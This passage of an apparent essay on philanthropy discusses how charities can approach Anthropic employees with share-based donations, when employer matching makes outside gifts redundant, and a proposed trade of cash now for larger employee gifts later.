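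### How should charities approach the new donors?

Each charity has a reason to contact Anthropic's employees directly, but hundreds of charities doing so would waste a lot of time. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a WhatsApp group where someone asked for recommendations to pass on to employees, and people immediately sent in their own projects, many of which didn't fit the request. The post advises charities to become "legibly excellent" rather than send cold emails, so that employees can see for themselves that the work is good.

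One adviser to major donors reported that most of the employees they had spoken to would rather find a fund manager they trust than judge individual charities. Someone else objected that the people running the existing funds think too much alike, and that sending most of the money through those funds would give a few dozen people too much power. That person preferred something like the FTX Future Fund's regranting program, but accepted that it would waste more money.

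If most AI company employees follow Coefficient's advice, the field will have more money but much the same funding gaps, and a small donor can keep looking for projects that Coefficient doesn't fund. If hundreds of employees choose for themselves, the gaps will be harder to predict, and some of today's may close.

### Can employees replace an outsider's gift more cheaply?

An Anthropic employee with a 3:1 match can pledge $250 in shares and have $1,000 go to charity. A newer employee with a 1:1 match has to pledge $500 for the same result. Someone outside the company has to give the full $1,000, so it may seem that outsiders should leave AI safety donations to Anthropic's staff.

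That would be right only if the employee pledged extra shares because the outsider didn't give, and hadn't yet reached the matching limit. Shares that employees have already pledged are matched whichever charity gets the money. If an employee uses $1,000 of that money to replace an outsider's gift, some other charity gets $1,000 less. The match makes it cheaper for employees to pledge more, but it doesn't reduce the value of the money they have already pledged.

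An outsider's gift is redundant if AI company employees would have filled the same gap in time. This is funging, with the employees as the large funder. Redundancy is more likely for a popular research group that can wait until summer than for a group that needs money in January, refuses employees' gifts or spends the money on political campaigns, which donor-advised funds can't support.

Outsiders have cash now, while employees will have much more later, so they could also trade. Suppose the funding of an employee's favorite group is about to triple. On the logarithmic assumption, $1,000 now does as much good there as $3,000 next year. An outsider could give that group $1,000 now, and the employee could send $2,000 next year to a charity the outsider chooses. Both would benefit as long as a year's delay reduces the money's value to the outsider's charity by less than half. A donor adviser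 who raised this idea warned that such deals easily go wrong between people who share only some of their goals. The outsider would also bear all the risk that the share price falls or the employee changes their mind before the second payment.
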